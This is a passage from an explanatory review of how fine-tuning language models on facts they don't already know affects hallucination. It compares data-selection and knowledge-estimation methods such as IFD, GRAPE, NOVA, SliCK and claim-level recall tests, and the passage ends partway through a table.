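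The training answers in the three versions still differed in length, averaging 16.5, 13.8 and 12.6 claims, because unknown claims are rarer than known ones. Becker and colleagues name this as the factor they did not control. It probably doesn't explain why the 100% student did best, since longer training answers tend to teach a student to give more detail and so make more errors. The answers in the 0% version may also be unnatural, because they keep a subject's obscure details and leave out the well-known facts. The test covers only one base model and one dataset, so other models may respond differently.

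### Larger datasets and later training stages

Open Assistant is small, so a student might guess only because it has seen too few examples. Becker and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the same base model on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset.

| Qwen 3 4B trained on | FActScore, biographies | FActScore, WildHalu | Average on coding, mathematics and other general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
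| Open Assistant | 34.1 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Tülu 3 | 33.3 | 77.2 | 74.2 |

The larger dataset made the student more capable in general and slightly more accurate on WildHalu, but did not improve its biographies. The student refused only one of 500 biography requests. These results fit the imitation argument if the new data has the same mismatch as the old, but the researchers did not measure how many of Tülu 3's claims the base model knew.

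Later training did change how students answered. OLMo 3 is an openly documented model whose developers released a version after each stage of training, first SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Becker and colleagues tested all three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on biographies.

| OLMo 3 7B after | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
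| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 34.7 |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 66.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 72.4 |

Much of the increase again comes from refusals. But refusals do not explain all of it, because the final version produced slightly more true claims than the SFT version while writing 220 fewer biographies. On WildHalu, FActScore rose by less than 3 points over the same stages.

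These results suggest that a tendency to guess after SFT may not last, which fits Schulman's view that a student needs feedback on its own answers. But some kinds of feedback can make a student less accurate. When Lin and colleagues used DPO to make their Llama 2 70B student better at following instructions, its FActScore on biographies fell from 44.7 to 42.3, and wrong facts rose from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography. The reward favored detailed answers, and the student gave details whether or not it knew them.

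### Studies that found little harm

By contrast, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on several instruction datasets and found no average loss on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The base model averaged 53.1%, and a student trained on LIMA averaged 55.9%. The best students, trained on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them in more detail, averaged about 56.5%. All of these students trained for 15 epochs, five times as many as those of Wu and colleagues, so shorter training can't explain why they did better.

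The tests are a more likely reason. Zhao and colleagues used classification tasks such as school science questions, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A student model passes if it ranks the right option above the others, so these tests don't measure how much it says or whether it answers at all. A model can rank the options correctly and still invent a birthplace when asked for a biography.

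A multiple-choice test may miss much of the effect of removing unknown claims from training data. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, a student model trained on the original Open Assistant answers scored 54.4% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and one trained with unknown claims removed scored 55.5%. On biographies, 36.0% of the claims in the first model's answers were supported, compared with 56.2% for the second.

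Training on LIMA raised the average in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but in Wu and colleagues' experiment, the student trained on LIMA alone had a lower share of true claims on biographies than any student trained only on LFRQA. The base models differ, so the comparison is loose, but the results are compatible if LIMA teaches a student both to use its knowledge well and to give more detail than it can support.

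Multiple-choice tests can still detect harm from unfamiliar facts. Ghosal and colleagues found it on MMLU history questions by comparing students trained on better-known questions with students trained on lesser-known questions from the same exam. Zhao and colleagues instead compared their students with a base model that had received no instruction training. In that comparison, a student's score can rise even if unknown facts harm it, because it may gain more from learning how to approach the task than it loses from those facts. A student trained on the same answers without the unknown facts might have scored higher still, but Zhao and colleagues did not train one.

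The short-answer results of Gekhman and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Wu and colleagues. When Gekhman and colleagues added unknown facts to known ones, they found almost no harm if they stopped training after 5 to 10 epochs. Wu and colleagues found lower truthfulness after only 3. These epoch counts are not directly comparable, because the datasets and learning rates differ. The Llama student may have memorized more of its unknown facts in 3 epochs than the PaLM student did in 5.

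The two studies also measure different kinds of error. Gekhman and colleagues mostly detect failures on known questions, and a student that gives only short answers can't show whether it tends to volunteer details. A student writing a biography chooses how many claims to make, and it could learn to match its demonstrator's level of detail long before it memorizes the demonstrator's facts. Students in the short-answer experiments of Kaplan and colleagues likewise learned the format before most of the new facts.

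If that is right, early stopping would protect the facts a student already knows but would come too late to prevent the habit of adding unsupported detail. To test this, researchers could have the student write biographies after every epoch, then count the false claims in them and the unknown training facts it has memorized. If false claims increase before the student has memorized many of those facts, that would suggest a learned habit rather than damaged memory.

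## Why a quality score cannot tell what the student knows

Developers can't use a quality score to find the facts in their training data that a model doesn't know, because an answer gets the same score whichever model they train.

### One score, two students

The term k(x, y; M) is the share of an answer's claims that the student M can produce from its own parameters. Unlike the quality score Q(x, y), it changes with the student. A developer might want to keep an answer only if its quality is at least 4 out of 5 and the student knows at least half of its claims. The numbers in this table are invented.

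| Answer | Q | k, small student | k, large student | Right decision, small student | Right decision, large student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Ernest Holmes" (founder of Science of Mind) | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | Keep | Keep |
| "Hubbard County" (location of Benedict) | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | Drop | Keep |
| A detailed biography of Ernest Holmes | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Drop | Keep |
| A rambling answer that names Ernest Holmes | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | Drop | Drop |

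A cut-off of 4 sorts all four answers correctly for the large student but sorts two wrongly for the small one. A cut-off of 4.8 keeps only the biography and sorts two answers wrongly for each student. No cut-off works for the small student, because the answer that should be kept has the same score as "Hubbard County" and a lower score than the biography, and both of those should be dropped.

Any rule that uses only the prompt and the answer makes the same decision for both students. Where the right decision differs between the students, the rule is wrong for one of them. If the right decisions differ on a share D of the data, the rule's error rates for the two students add up to at least D. Turning the score into a training weight doesn't help, because each answer still gets the same weight for both students.

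The argument leaves open that quality could correlate with what one particular student knows, for example if raters preferred answers about famous subjects. But a developer would have to test the student to find out, and the correlation might not hold for the next student. The argument also depends on the assumption that known and unknown answers need different treatment, which has to be tested by experiment.

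### Better graders have the same blind spot

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every answer in Alpaca from 0 to 5. The prompt contained the instruction, any accompanying input and the answer. The researchers kept the 9,229 of 52,002 answers that scored at least 4.5. They fine-tuned both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on these answers, although the larger model presumably knew more of the facts in them.

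GPT-4 preferred these students' answers to those of students trained on all of Alpaca. On MMLU, the 7B student trained on answers selected for accuracy scored 38.8%, compared with 36.9% for one trained on equally many random answers and 40.9% for one trained on the full set. But MMLU doesn't measure how often a student makes up facts in a long answer.

A perfect grader would remove every false answer and still keep "Hubbard County". So would a fact-checker with a search engine, because it compares the answer with the world. A weak grader might happen to protect a weak student if it didn't know about Benedict either and gave the answer a low score. As graders improve, their scores get closer to the truth, which is the same for every student, so the scores don't show what a particular student knows.

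Many developers instead use a reward model, trained to predict human ratings, but it too takes only the prompt and the answer as input.

### Why higher scores may mean more unknown facts

Raters tend to like detail, and added details are often obscure. For example, LIMA's makers chose its answers to be helpful, and one answer cites a 2009 paper to support a claim about brain cells. Wu and colleagues think this reference is probably too niche for a model to have learned well in pre-training.

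Some scorers learn this preference directly. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built one for DEITA, a family of models fine-tuned on automatically selected data. They had ChatGPT improve the answers in 2,000 Alpaca examples five times in a row, mainly by making them more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed. ChatGPT then ranked and scored the six versions of each answer side by side, and the researchers trained a LLaMA model to predict the scores. The full DEITA method also selects for complex instructions and variety.

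One test used only the quality scorer to pick 6,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 that contained many poor answers. A student trained on these scored 5.67 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 10. Random selection gave 4.93, and choosing the longest answers gave 5.65. In a pool of better data, the scorer's advantage over length was larger (6.19 against 5.94). At least in the poorer pool, then, a developer could get most of the scorer's benefit by choosing the longest answers.

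Selecting for quality probably brings in more unknown facts with some datasets but not others. If most of the low-rated answers are false or garbled, it mainly removes errors. If nearly all the answers are correct, the ratings depend more on detail, and the best-rated answers may contain the most claims the student doesn't know.

### Scores that use the student's own probabilities

Some selection methods do take the student into account, usually through the loss it assigns to an answer before fine-tuning. The two-student argument does not apply to these methods, but they still do not measure whether the student knows the facts in the answer.

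#### Instruction-following difficulty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced a score called instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how little the prompt helps the student predict the answer:

IFD(x, y; M) = ℓ(y | x) / ℓ(y)

Here ℓ is the student's average loss per token. The numerator is the loss with the prompt, and the denominator is the loss without it. A value near 0 means the prompt makes the answer easy to predict, and a value of 1 means the prompt doesn't help. The researchers discard answers that score above 1, since the prompt and answer probably don't belong together, and train on the highest-scoring answers that remain. Before computing the scores, they train the student briefly on about 1,000 varied examples to give it some experience of following instructions.

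Suppose the student's losses are 0.1 for "Ernest Holmes" and 6.9 for "Hubbard County", as in the earlier invented example. Suppose also that they would be 8 and 9 without the questions. The IFD scores are then about 0.01 and 0.77, so the method would drop the known fact and keep the unknown one.

A high score doesn't mean that an answer contains facts the student doesn't know, either. A poem might have a loss of 2.4 with the prompt and 3.0 without it, because the poet's words are hard to predict from the prompt. Its score is 0.8, about the same as for "Hubbard County", though the poem may contain no facts.

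Li and colleagues justify the score by arguing that current models learned most of their knowledge in pre-training and only need to learn to follow instructions. That assumption fails for facts the student doesn't know. A student trained on the 5% of Alpaca with the highest usable scores won more comparisons than it lost against the official Alpaca model, whether GPT-4 or people judged them, but it scored 36.5% on MMLU, compared with the official model's 41.7%. Unknown facts may not be the reason, since Chen and colleagues found that training on a smaller random set also lowered MMLU scores.

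IFD also did badly when Liu and colleagues used it to select from their poorer pool. The student scored 2.46 on MT-Bench, about half its score with random selection. In the better pool, IFD did slightly better than random selection.

Some researchers compute IFD with a small model instead of the student. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025), for example, uses GPT-2 for efficiency on large datasets. Li and colleagues cite a finding that weak and strong models give consistent IFD scores. If so, IFD mostly reflects properties of the text rather than what a particular student knows. A score from GPT-2 is also the same for every student, so the two-student argument applies here too.

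*Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) computes instruction-following difficulty (IFD) with the student, Qwen3.5-4B, and keeps the top tenth of the usable examples. Facts the student does not know are probably less of a problem in translation, because the source text supplies most of the content.

#### The most probable answer

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, prefer answers that the student finds easy to predict. Their method, GRAPE, collects several answers to each prompt, usually from different models, and keeps the one to which the base model gives the highest probability:

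y* = argmax_j p_M(y_j | x)

GRAPE chooses between answers to the same prompt and doesn't drop prompts. If every candidate answer says that Benedict is in Hubbard County, GRAPE keeps the most predictably worded one, so the unknown fact stays in the data.

Wording can also outweigh facts when the candidates differ. Suppose two answers each have 51 tokens, 50 of wording and one that states a fact. In the first, the wording has a loss of 1.0 per token and the fact is unknown, with a loss of 6.9, for a total of 56.9. In the second, the wording has a loss of 1.2 per token and the fact is known, with a loss of 0.1, for a total of 60.1. GRAPE would choose the first answer, despite its unknown fact, because its style is more familiar.

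GRAPE works well on the tests its developers chose. In mathematics and coding, where they first checked that the final answers were right, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5% with GRAPE and 38.8% when all the training answers came from the strongest model, Llama 3.1 405B. In an experiment with general instruction data, the student scored 52.7% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA with GRAPE and 51.4% with randomly chosen candidates. These results show that a good answer for one student may not be the best for another, but they don't show whether the gains come from style or knowledge.

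Zhang and colleagues also warn against taking the idea to its limit. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4% when they fine-tuned the base model on answers from an already fine-tuned copy of itself, compared with 36.8% when they fine-tuned it on the original data. They attribute the lower score to a loss of variety in the answers.

#### Compatibility-adjusted reward

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) combine quality with the student's loss. They had 20 teacher models answer the same prompts and fine-tuned five small base models, the students, on the answers. Within a model family, larger teachers usually got higher scores from reward models but often produced worse students. For example, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was a better teacher than the 27-billion-parameter version for almost every student.

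To predict which teacher suits a student, they divide the average reward r of a teacher's answers by a term that grows with the student's average loss L on them:

CAR(D, M) = r(D) / (1 + β · L(D, M))

D is the whole set of answers from one teacher, and β, set to 3 here, controls how much the loss matters. With invented numbers, a teacher with a reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0 scores 2.5, while one with a reward of 11 and a loss of 1.2 scores about 2.4. The student would therefore train on the first teacher's answers, even though their reward is lower.

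The researchers compared each score's ranking of the teachers with the students' actual performance, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect prediction. Averaged over the five students, the correlation was 0.889 for compatibility-adjusted reward, 0.871 for the best reward model alone and 0.837 for IFD computed with the student. Adding the student's loss to a good reward model therefore improved the prediction only slightly. However, the researchers measured performance by how often GPT judges preferred the student's answers, so the test could easily miss an increase in false claims.

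Xu and colleagues take a low loss as a sign that an answer fits the student's existing knowledge and capabilities. Like GRAPE, their score doesn't separate unfamiliar facts from unfamiliar style. It is also an average over a whole dataset, so it can't be used to identify which answers contain the unknown facts.

### Does selecting for quality increase hallucination?

Si and colleagues provide the most relevant test, because they compared several selection methods and counted false claims in long answers. Their own method, NOVA, combines a quality score with a measure of familiarity, which it computes by sampling ten answers from the student and comparing them with each other and with the target. They compared it with three others:

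- IFD, as described above.
- CaR, which selects for quality and variety. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with compatibility-adjusted reward.
- Nuggets, which favors examples that noticeably improve a model's performance on other tasks when they appear in its prompt.

Llama 3 8B students were fine-tuned on either the top-rated 5% of Alpaca or the top-rated 5% of a version with answers by GPT-4, then asked for 500 biographies. No student refused any of them, so refusals don't inflate these FActScores. The number of false claims is estimated from the FActScore and the average number of claims per biography.

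| Training data | Alpaca: FActScore | Alpaca: claims per biography | Alpaca: false claims | GPT-4 version: FActScore | GPT-4 version: claims per biography | GPT-4 version: false claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full data | 42.4 | 17.1 | 9.8 | 41.9 | 32.0 | 18.6 |
| IFD, 5% | 48.1 | 21.0 | 10.9 | 46.7 | 39.2 | 20.9 |
| CaR, 5% | 47.9 | 16.2 | 8.4 | 46.9 | 41.1 | 21.8 |
| Nuggets, 5% | 48.2 | 18.3 | 9.5 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 22.3 |
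| NOVA, 5% | 50.3 | 17.9 | 8.9 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 16.7 |

The FActScores don't support the warning by Si and colleagues that selecting for quality can encourage hallucination. All three rival methods scored higher than training on the full data, though lower than NOVA. The researchers also selected 10% and 15% of the data, and repeated the Alpaca experiment with two other base models. In the 36 resulting comparisons with the full data, a rival method had a lower FActScore on biographies only once, by 0.2 points. On LongFact, which asks for long descriptions of objects and concepts, the rival methods scored lower in ten comparisons, but never by more than 1.3 points.

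The number of false claims gives some support to the warning. When the answers came from GPT-4, students trained on the rival selections made between two and four more false claims per biography than the student trained on the full data. A larger share of their claims was true, but they made more claims in total. This would be expected if these methods favor detailed answers. On the original Alpaca data at 5%, only IFD increased the number of false claims.

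The comparison with the full data has a serious weakness because all the students trained for three epochs. Those trained on 5% of the data therefore took a twentieth as many training steps and had less opportunity to absorb unknown facts. With Llama 3 8B, every method's FActScore also fell as the selection grew from 5% to 15%, though with the older LLaMA 1 most scores rose slightly. Si and colleagues didn't include a random 5% in these comparisons, so some or all of the rival methods' gains may come from training on less data. The comparison between methods at the same size is more reliable. In that comparison, NOVA led the best rival by 2.1 points on Alpaca and 3.3 on the GPT-4 version.

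### Averaging quality and familiarity

NOVA reduces unfamiliar material but doesn't eliminate it, because it averages each pair's ranks for familiarity and quality. A good rank on one can make up for a poor rank on the other. If the two rankings were unrelated, a pair would need an average rank within about the top 16% to be in the top 5% overall. The highest-quality pair could therefore be selected even if nearly a third of the data were more familiar to the student.

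The researchers also selected 5% of the GPT-4 version using one ranking at a time to see what each contributes. They report MT-Bench scores out of 100.

| Selection | FActScore on biographies | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full data | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Quality only, 5% | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Familiarity only, 5% | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Both, 5% | 50.5 | 64.6 |

At the same size, selecting for familiarity gave a FActScore 11.9 points higher than selecting for quality. This is the study's strongest evidence that a quality score leaves out something about the student. Selecting for quality alone also did worse on biographies than IFD, CaR or Nuggets. It still did slightly better than training on the full data, but without a random 5% for comparison, it isn't clear whether selecting for quality helped or whether it did harm that was outweighed by the benefit of a smaller training set.

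The result may not apply to every quality score. The researchers trained their scorer on 3,751 Alpaca pairs that language experts had revised, and measured quality by the amount of revision. With only 0.3 billion parameters, the scorer probably stores few facts and responds mostly to features such as fluency. A scorer that rewards expert detail might select answers with more unknown facts.

Selecting data by familiarity alone lowered the MT-Bench score by 15.7 points compared with using the full data. Averaging the familiarity and quality ranks recovered all of that loss and kept more than half of the FActScore gain over selecting by quality alone. But Nuggets followed instructions better than NOVA on the GPT-4 version, scoring 1.6 to 2.9 points higher on MT-Bench at every size.

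The method also raised the FActScore of Llama 3 70B, from 53.7 with the full data to 60.9. Training the 70B model on the pairs chosen for the 8B model, and vice versa, would test the two-student argument directly. If knowledge of the particular student matters, each model should do better with its own selection.

Si and colleagues' examples suggest why choosing training pairs by familiarity alone makes a poor assistant. The most familiar pair in Alpaca is a request for the opposite of "assured", with the answer "Doubtful". The least familiar is a request for five songs for a summer party. A student trained mostly on pairs like the first gets little practice at writing full answers, and may also make fewer false claims only because it learns to write less. The playlist ranks last even though the student may know all five songs, because it could have suggested many other good playlists.

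## How to measure whether the student knows an answer

Developers can't read a list of known facts out of a model's parameters, so they have to infer k(x, y; M), the share of an answer's claims that the student can produce, from what the student writes or from the probabilities it assigns. The result depends heavily on the test. When Becker and colleagues applied five versions of one test to the same claims and the same student, the share of claims that passed ranged from 54% to 85%.

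### Short answers

For short answers, SliCK rests on an estimated probability:

P_Correct(q, a; M, T) ≈ correct answers / answers generated

Here q is the question, a is the reference answer, M is the model and T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At T = 0 the model always gives its most probable answer. Gekhman and colleagues used T = 0.5 for the random samples. SliCK defines its four categories by ranges of these two estimates.

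There is no independent record of what a model knows, so the researchers tested a prediction. If the base model lacks a fact and the training data doesn't contain it, the student should still get that question wrong after fine-tuning. They trained students on five datasets and tested each at two stopping points. In these ten tests, the students correctly answered between 0.4% and 3.2% of the Unknown questions and between 6.5% and 17.2% of the WeaklyKnown ones. Accuracy across the four categories followed the expected order in every test.

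Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022 to let a model judge its own answers. Gekhman and colleagues used the reference answer as the proposed answer and called a pair unknown if P(True) was below some threshold. When the two methods labeled the same share of test questions unknown, students later correctly answered many more of the questions labeled unknown by P(True) than of those labeled unknown by SliCK. A base model may be bad at judging an answer even when it can produce one. Gekhman and colleagues describe the comparison as preliminary.

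SliCK takes a lot of computation because it generates 170 answers per pair, or more than 15 million for the whole dataset. Using fewer than ten sets of example questions would reduce this, but students then got more of the supposedly unknown questions right. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict from the question alone whether a language model knows the answer, using the share of correct samples as the training target. A developer could sample answers for only part of a dataset and use such a predictor for the rest, but this would introduce more errors.

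SliCK sometimes labels known facts as unknown and unknown facts as known. It counts an answer as correct only if the answer matches the reference exactly, so a student that always uses a different name for the right place would appear not to know the answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that did not match and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the reference, and 4 were more or less specific than the reference.

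Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. One correct answer among the 160 random samples is enough to make a pair WeaklyKnown. If a student guesses right 1% of the time and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80%. This matters most for questions with few plausible answers. Only 5% of the training questions about which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those about where a person was born. Guessing may explain part of the gap. The check on Unknown questions can't detect this error, because the mislabeled pairs are labeled Known.

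### The probability of a claim

A program can't match two paragraphs the way it matches two names, so long answers need a different test. One option is to look at the probabilities the student gives to the words of the target. But a word can be improbable for reasons unrelated to facts, as the loss-based scores showed.

In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues distinguish three things a model can be uncertain about: which claim to make next, how to word it, and what the fact is. Only the last matters for fact-checking. Their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is designed to leave out the other two. For a single word, the idea is

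CCP = P(words with the same meaning) / P(words that complete the same kind of claim)

Suppose the target reads "Benedict is a small community in Minnesota". After "in", the student assigns a probability of 0.10 to "Minnesota", 0.02 to the abbreviation "Minn." and 0.28 to all other states together (the figures are invented). The remaining 0.60 goes to words that would begin a different kind of statement, such as "northern". The CCP divides the 0.12 for both forms of Minnesota by the 0.40 for all states, which gives 0.30, compared with a plain probability of 0.10 for "Minnesota". The student therefore rates Minnesota as a fairly likely state, even though it would probably have generated a different kind of statement.

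The values for the words in a claim are then combined into one score. Wu and colleagues use a score that rises with uncertainty, and they treat the quarter of claims with the highest scores as uncertain. This cut-off always marks a quarter of the claims as uncertain, whether the student knows all of them or none.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether CCP could separate true from false claims in text that their fine-tuned students wrote. They chose the threshold that worked best on those same claims. The highest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and on false claims) was about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

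The 62% result shows that CCP is weak at detecting false claims. It does not show how well CCP finds unknown facts in training data, because a student can be confident of a false claim or doubt a true one that it happened to guess.

CCP takes little compute because the student only has to score existing text. But Becker and colleagues point out that the score is sensitive to a claim's phrasing and position. Position matters because the student sees everything that comes before the claim. If an earlier sentence places Benedict in Hubbard County, a student that knows the county is in Minnesota will give "Minnesota" a high probability even if it knows nothing about Benedict.

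### Agreement between whole answers

NOVA, the method of Si and colleagues, measures familiarity by combining a consistency score and an agreement score. Both scores come from ten answers sampled from the student for each prompt at a temperature of 0.7.

For the consistency score, the researchers represent each answer by a vector, the student's internal activity at the answer's last token. They then compute the differential entropy of the ten vectors, a measure of how widely they are spread:

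F_ins = ½ log((2πe)^d · det Σ)

where d is the number of dimensions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. A low value means that the answers are similar.

For the agreement score, a second model judges whether one answer follows from another. Two answers go into the same cluster if each follows from the other. The target is assigned to the cluster in which the largest share of answers matches it, and the score is that cluster's share of all ten answers:

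F_res = k_target / 10

If seven answers and the target all name Ernest Holmes, even in different words, F_res is 0.7. If no answer matches the target, the score should be 0, although the published formula doesn't define which cluster to choose in that case. Familiarity is the ratio F_res / F_ins.

This ratio makes sense only if F_ins is positive, and differential entropy can be negative. The table shows what happens then, with invented values.

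| Answers that agree with the target | F_ins | Familiarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 1 of 10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 9 of 10 | −2 | −0.45 |
| 1 of 10 | −2 | −0.05 |

When the entropy is negative, the less familiar answer gets the higher score, and the entropy would usually be negative. Ten vectors can vary in at most nine independent directions, but Llama 3 8B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so the determinant of their covariance matrix is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. A common fix is to add a small constant to the variance in every direction. With a constant of 0.001, the entropy would be around −8,300 for any typical set of answers, and pairs whose target matched none of the student's answers would rank first.

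NOVA's actual rankings don't look like this, since the most familiar pair in Alpaca was a simple request for an antonym. The last step of the published derivation may explain why. It replaces the entropy with

½ Σ λᵢ + G

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ (the variances along its main directions) and G is a positive constant. A correct derivation would have the logarithms of the eigenvalues here. Without them, the expression is no longer the differential entropy, but it is always positive. It also approaches G when the answers are alike, as Si and colleagues say F_ins does.

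If their program uses this version, G is about 5,800 for Llama 3 8B, so F_ins may vary little between prompts. It could still affect the ranking by breaking ties, because F_res has only eleven possible values. Averaging the ranks for consistency and agreement, as NOVA does for familiarity and quality, would avoid the problem with signs.

Si and colleagues tested the scores by training students on the selected data. Using both scores gave a FActScore of 50.5 on biographies, compared with 47.6 without the consistency score and 48.3 without the agreement score. These results show that both scores help with selection, but not that the selected answers contain only known facts. At a temperature of 0, where all ten answers are the same, the FActScore fell to 43.6.

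For Alpaca's 52,002 prompts, the method needs about 520,000 full answers from the student. It also needs 5.7 million judgments to compare each prompt's answers with each other and with the target in both directions, though the model making these judgments has only 0.3 billion parameters.

NOVA's larger limitation is that it compares whole answers. Two biographies that differ in one detail don't entail each other, so a long target may match none of the student's answers even if the student knows nearly every claim in it. The score also can't identify which claim the student doesn't know.

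### Questions about each claim

Becker and colleagues' recall test extends SliCK's approach to long answers by turning each claim into questions. GPT-5 mini splits the target into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that make sense without the original prompt. The student answers every question twice, and GPT-5 mini labels each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.

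Let e_j be the number of supporting answers to question j, and d_j the number of contradicting ones. The claim counts as known if

- e_j ≥ 1 for at least two questions, and
- d_j ≥ 1 for at most two questions.

One answer in Open Assistant contains the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions asked for both the city and the year. Qwen 3 4B gave the right year in nine of its ten answers, but in three it named the wrong city (Lwów, Kraków or Lublin). The results were as follows, in no particular order:

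| Question | Supporting answers | Contradicting answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 0 |

All five questions have a supporting answer, so the claim meets the first condition. But three of them also have a contradicting answer, one more than the rule allows, so the claim counts as unknown. If two of the wrong cities had been answers to the same question, the claim would have passed. The same training answer also produced a nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596. That claim passed with only four supporting answers, because the other six counted as unrelated rather than contradicting.

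#### How strict the rule is

If every answer either supports or contradicts the claim, the student has to answer at least three of the five questions correctly both times. Assuming independent answers, the chance of passing is then:

| Share of answers that are right | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 48% |
| 90% | 95% |

A fact that the student gets right 70% of the time therefore has a roughly even chance of passing, and could pass on one run and fail on the next. In practice about a quarter of the answers were unrelated, which makes contradictions rarer.

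SliCK would almost certainly classify all three of these facts as Known, so "unknown" means different things in the two studies. Some claims that fail the recall test are probably like SliCK's MaybeKnown pairs, which were the best training data in the short-answer experiments. A developer who removes every claim that fails may therefore remove useful ones.

Becker and colleagues chose the rule to guard against two kinds of bad question. Some questions give away the answer, so support from a single question isn't enough. Others are so vague that they have several right answers, so a few contradictions shouldn't disqualify a claim. Changing the thresholds changes the outcome considerably:

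| Support required | Questions with a contradiction allowed | Claims that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer to each of two questions (the default) | 2 | 79.4% |
| One answer to one question | 2 | 83.2% |
| One answer to each of two questions | Any number | 84.7% |
| One answer to each of two questions | 0 | 62.3% |
| Both answers to each of three questions | 2 | 53.6% |

With the default rule, 80.7% of the claims passed for a second student, OLMo 3 7B. This is similar to the first student's total, but the two models may know different facts.

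#### Errors and costs

Of the 8,199 claims that failed for Qwen, 392 had at least six supporting answers out of ten, like the one about Warsaw. Another 1,575 failed with no contradicting answers. One of these was that a large language model is trained to process and generate human language. The student mostly answered "language model" or "NLP model" without "large", and GPT-5 mini judged those answers unrelated. The student very likely knew this fact, so the failure seems to come from the question and the judge.

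The whole process cost $43.98 in fees for GPT-5 mini, or about 1.3 cents per training answer:

| Step | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Splitting answers into claims | $1.98 |
| Writing questions | $27.64 |
| Judging the student's answers | $10.92 |
| Rewriting the training answers | $3.44 |

At the same rate, a million training answers would cost about $12,700. These figures exclude the computing needed to run the student, which wrote almost 400,000 short answers, or ten per claim. SliCK uses far more, 170 per pair, but one training answer contains many claims. Becker and colleagues consider the method too expensive in its present form for large datasets and suggest that it is more useful for diagnosis.

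### What counts as knowing

All these tests measure what a student can produce under certain conditions, but a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which Becker and colleagues cite, counts a fact as known only if the model consistently answers differently phrased questions about it. It found that failures of recall, rather than missing facts, are the main limit on how accurately models answer from memory. If so, the student stores many of the facts that these tests classify as unknown.

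SliCK's validation can't distinguish facts the student lacks from facts it has stored but can't access, because the student would fail in both cases. Recall may still be a better criterion than storage for choosing training data, because the simulation by Ghosal and colleagues showed that even facts from pre-training can make poor training data if the model stores them weakly.

A student may fail to name a place's county at once but work it out after writing down the nearest towns. None of these tests is designed to allow such intermediate steps. Whether a test should allow them depends on the training answer. If that answer states the county immediately, the student has to learn to produce it without the steps, so a test of direct recall matches the training more closely.

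Some students hold a definite false belief. One training answer correctly states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, but all ten of Qwen's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. Training on this claim has to replace a settled answer, as in the incompatible data of Ren and colleagues, whereas the answers to the Benedict question were only scattered guesses.

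SliCK labels both cases Unknown. NOVA's consistency score could distinguish them, because the student's answers about dark matter are all alike, but F_res is 0 in both cases, so dividing it by the entropy gives 0 for both. The recall test records contradictions but doesn't check whether they agree with each other.

The tests also don't check whether a claim is true, so a developer needs a separate test for accuracy. For example, if a training answer wrongly gave dark matter's share of all matter as 27%, that claim would still pass the recall test for Qwen.

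The question's wording also affects the result. SliCK varies the example questions in the prompt but always words the test question the same way. A student that fails on "Where is Benedict located?" might succeed with "Which county is Benedict, Minnesota in?", though the second version gives away the state. The recall test varies the question, but five questions can all have the same fault, as the Warsaw example shows.

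Finally, an answer can require knowledge that isn't stated in it. To write a haiku, a student has to know that the form has three lines and a set pattern of syllables, although neither is stated in the poem. Becker and colleagues include such unstated claims in their test, while CCP covers only stated ones. It is hard to decide which unstated claims to include. For a short program that generates Tribonacci numbers, the claims included that the keyword "def" begins a function definition in Python. The only claim that failed was that a Tribonacci index is a non-negative integer. Some of the student's answers started counting at 1 instead of 0, which is more a difference of convention than a gap in knowledge.

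### What a usable filter requires

To filter out facts the student doesn't know, a developer needs access to the exact base model they will fine-tune, and some methods need more access than others.

| Method | What it needs from the base model | What it scores | What the student writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
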